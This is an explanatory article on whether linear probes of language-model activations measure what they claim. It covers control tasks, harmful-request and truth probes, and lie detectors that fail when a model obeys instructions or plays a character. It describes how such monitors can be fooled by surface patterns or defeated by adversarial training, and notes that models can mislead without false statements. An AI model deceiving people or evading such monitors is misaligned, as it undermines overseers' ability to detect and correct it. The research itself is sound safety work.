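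*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter version of this check for position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

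### Near-copies and control tasks

Suppose the company had written 100 scenarios, had a language model reword each one ten times, and given all ten versions the same label. If it then trained the probe on a random 80% of the 1,000 replies, each test reply would have about seven near-copies in the training set, and the probe could score well by recognising scenarios rather than the behaviour.

Splitting by scenario prevents this and also shows how small the test set really is. If the probe gets all ten versions of a scenario right or all ten wrong, 200 test replies give only as much information as 20 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is then 8.9 percentage points instead of 2.8. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* keeps the correct and incorrect answers to a question together when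 splitting the data and computing confidence intervals. Gao applies the same rule to the calibration set.

To test the procedure itself, the company can shuffle its training labels and check that the probe's AUROC on new replies averages 0.5. A higher average points to a fault such as choosing the best of 32 layers on the test set. But shuffling labels reply by reply can't reveal that a probe recognises scenarios, because it gives near-copies different labels.

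A control task gives them the same random label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the idea for probes that predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random label. "Walk" might become an adjective.
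2. Apply that label to every occurrence of the word in the training and test data.

Grammar can't predict these labels, so a probe succeeds only if it recognises the word and has learned its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective.

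*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its method reached 74.5% accuracy on such a task, 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations contain information about which word the model is reading, so a method that extracts information well may also do well on the control task. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show whether the probe learned the task itself or used information already in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

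The company can give each scenario a random label and train a probe to predict these labels. With a random split, high test accuracy would show that the probe can memorise scenarios. With a split by scenario, accuracy should be about 50%, because the labels are random and the probe has not seen the test scenarios.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Splitting by scenario doesn't help if every harmful scenario concerns weapons and every harmless one concerns cooking. To separate harm from phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded such requests to remove the original phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which use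 alarming words in innocent ways, such as killing a Python process.

Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on two new datasets of harmful requests, where they detected between 0% and 43% of the requests. These datasets contain no harmless requests, so the result depends on the threshold, and the probes' ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones may have declined less. When the researchers asked the language models whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. But this test used the original datasets, not the altered requests that the probes had misclassified.

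Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on surface patterns is inherent to probing, but an experiment with better-matched requests suggests that the training data is a large part of the problem. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) paired requests for harmful actions with similarly structured requests for legitimate work on the same topic. For example, one request might ask for help adapting malware for unauthorised use, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

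For each of five language models, Schwarz trained a difference-of-means probe on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 ordinary instructions. Schwarz used another 200 requests to choose the layer and a threshold that would catch about 95% of harmful requests. Each probe was then applied unchanged to two test sets. The first was a broad test of 320 other AdvBench requests and 250 harmless requests from XSTest, and the second was 70 matched pairs.

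| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
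| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes usually gave the harmful request a higher score than its partner, but the scores also varied by topic. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 5 and 4, and those about fraud score 2 and 1. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold that catches the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. With new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs, the error on the remaining pairs, averaged over the two classes, was still 23% to 33%.

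At the original thresholds, the same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, which contain alarming words. This low rate did not mean that the probes could correctly classify legitimate work on a dangerous topic. Wang and colleagues reported a much higher rate on XSTest, which shows how much such results depend on the probe, its training data and its threshold.

Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network, trained on the same 200 requests, made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. On three further sets, with 380 pairs in total, AUROCs were again lower than on the broad test. For the original probes, they were lower by 0.165 to 0.344.

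The distinction was nevertheless present in the activations. On the three models that Schwarz examined further, classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995. Classifiers trained on these pairs still reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. Two kinds of probe trained on a separate collection of 3,008 requests in 43 categories reached 0.943 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. These probes averaged over tokens instead of taking the largest value in each dimension, so the broader training data may not explain all of the improvement.

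Schwarz set criteria in advance for calling a result an "Entanglement Wall", including a large loss of AUROC and errors that persisted with newly chosen thresholds. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the two Qwen probes gave mixed results. Only one person labelled the requests, but a language model's separate labels matched 94% of that person's. Leaving out the 18 pairs with a contradicted label changed no AUROC by more than 0.023.

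For the sycophancy probe, a matched pair could contain the same enthusiastic reply to a good business plan and to a hopeless one. A probe that only detects enthusiasm would give both replies similar scores.

### The dispute over truth probes

Researchers have argued longest about shortcuts in probes that classify statements as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on Meta's LLaMA 30B. When trained without scientific statements, it correctly classified 81% to 83% of them, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised its accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

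An accuracy below 50% suggests that the classifier had found a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. For example, it might detect that "the earth" is associated with "orbiting the sun".

Their deeper objection is that researchers can train only on statements whose truth they can label with confidence. In such data, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Adding negations rules out one rival explanation, but not these two.

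Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered the empirical part of this criticism with simple statements that a city is in a country, and their negations. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 if the city is in the country named and −1 if it isn't. Then a = t in plain statements and a = −t in negated ones. With equal numbers of true and false statements of each type, a averages zero among both the true statements and the false ones, so a difference-of-means probe can't use a to separate them.

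On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probes also detected more than the likelihood of the text. Among negated vocabulary statements, true statements tended to be less likely, with a correlation of −0.89 between truth and the model's own log probability. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on data of this kind, whereas truth probes often worked well. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because their statements are uncontroversial, they can't separate truth from common belief.

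Later work also supported the idea that some general truth signal exists. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tests about 1,500 probes across 18 datasets on Llama-2-13b-chat. Of the probes in the middle and late layers, 36% kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the new data. This measure can make a weak probe look good, because if the best probe reaches only 60% accuracy, guessing at 50% keeps 83% of it. *Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes a classifier meant to handle negation and reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

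Part of the disagreement arises because new test sets often change style, subject and source together. Mishra and colleagues varied these separately in their medical questions, and changing the source lowered the probe's performance most.

### Lies, instructions and obedience

Bürger also contributed to a less favourable test, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). It had three language models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's answers as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character.

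In the first test, true answers come after the ordinary system prompt and false ones come after the character's, so a probe can predict the label from the prompt alone. In the second, both kinds of answer come after the character's prompt. A third test separates truth from obedience. The model has to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. The table shows the AUROC of several linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

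| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

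An AUROC near 0 means a probe almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The last row shows the results of von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data includes questions the model is told to answer wrongly, so that the true answer disobeys the instruction. As they point out, this makes its perfect score on the obedience test unsurprising. The result for characters is stronger evidence, because the training data included none.

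Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the tests for obedience, likely text and a character's private beliefs, but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt. The same-prompt test inserts true answers that the model would probably not have given in character, so it shares the problems of off-policy data. The result also depends on the definition of a lie. A probe that follows the character's beliefs fails this test, but it would pass if a lie had to contradict what the model accepts within its role.

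*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds a related problem in probes trained to distinguish instructions to deceive from instructions to be honest. These probes still separated the two on inserted replies that gave no answer and so could not be lies. They also failed to rank the model's actual lies consistently. The paper adds that data in which the model always answers truthfully can't be used to separate the correct answer from the model's output, because the two are the same.

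Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models can reliably mislead without stating anything false.

### Information the model may not use

A probe can predict a label from information that the language model ignores. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster who predicts share prices well by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts or trade on them. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for an activation pattern to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

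Researchers test for use by steering the model along the probe's direction and observing whether its output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a statement followed by "This statement is:" and measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They shifted the activations of false statements just far enough that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one, then computed

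effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones. If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises D for false statements to 0.56, the effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. The experiment also included the reverse shift. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter model on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

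| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Plain and negated statements about cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The model may use the information even if the effect is weak. The two methods classified these statements about equally well, but logistic regression also uses its weights to cancel out interfering features. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the LDA direction subtracts the second dimension to remove noise. Adding that direction to an activation therefore lowers the second dimension, even though sycophancy doesn't lower it.

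A strong effect also does not identify what the direction represents. The difference-of-means direction for likely text changed the model's answers considerably, even though it came from text that was neither true nor false. A probable reason is that truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in these vocabulary statements. The intervention shows that the output depends on something the shift changed, but further tests are needed to establish that this is truth.

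*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that shifting a premise along a truth direction affected the position of a related conclusion along it, which suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences. But context that should have been irrelevant to the truth also affected the probes' outputs.

An operator can use a probe even if the model ignores the probe's direction, as long as that direction remains correlated with the behaviour in real traffic. To claim that the model knows it is flattering someone, the operator would also need evidence that the model uses the direction. In either case, inputs or training designed to defeat the probe can make it less reliable.

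### What activations add to the text

Gao puts Alain and Bengio's argument, that activations contain nothing beyond the text, in formal terms. Let O be everything the language model has read and written, and A its activations. The weights are fixed, so A = f(O) for some function f, and any rule h that uses activations can be rewritten as a rule on the text, h(f(O)). The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe. In the notation of information theory,

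I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that anyone who already knows O learns nothing more about the label Y from A.

The argument assumes that the text monitor sees everything the model saw, including any hidden system prompt, and has unlimited computation, so it could reproduce f by running the language model itself. A real monitor has limited data and computation, so activations can still have an advantage. Gao notes that demonstrating this advantage requires a comparison with equal resources, or a curve of performance against the amount of training data.

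Some labels depend so strongly on f that the transcript is of little use without the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each question ten times and kept only those it answered the same way every time. They then gave it a hint that led it to change its answer, and removed replies that mentioned the "answer key" the hint came from. A reader of the transcript can check whether the new answer is correct, but can't tell whether the model would normally have answered differently.

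Schwarz's text classifiers show that the advantage of activations can depend on the training data. After training on the 200 broad requests, classifiers based on word or character sequences scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. The activation probes dropped much less, to between 0.701 and 0.860. But when the text classifiers learned from matched pairs, they reached about 0.95, and adding activations brought no measurable improvement. The label can therefore still be predicted well from the wording of the pairs, and a probe trained on them may also be using that wording.
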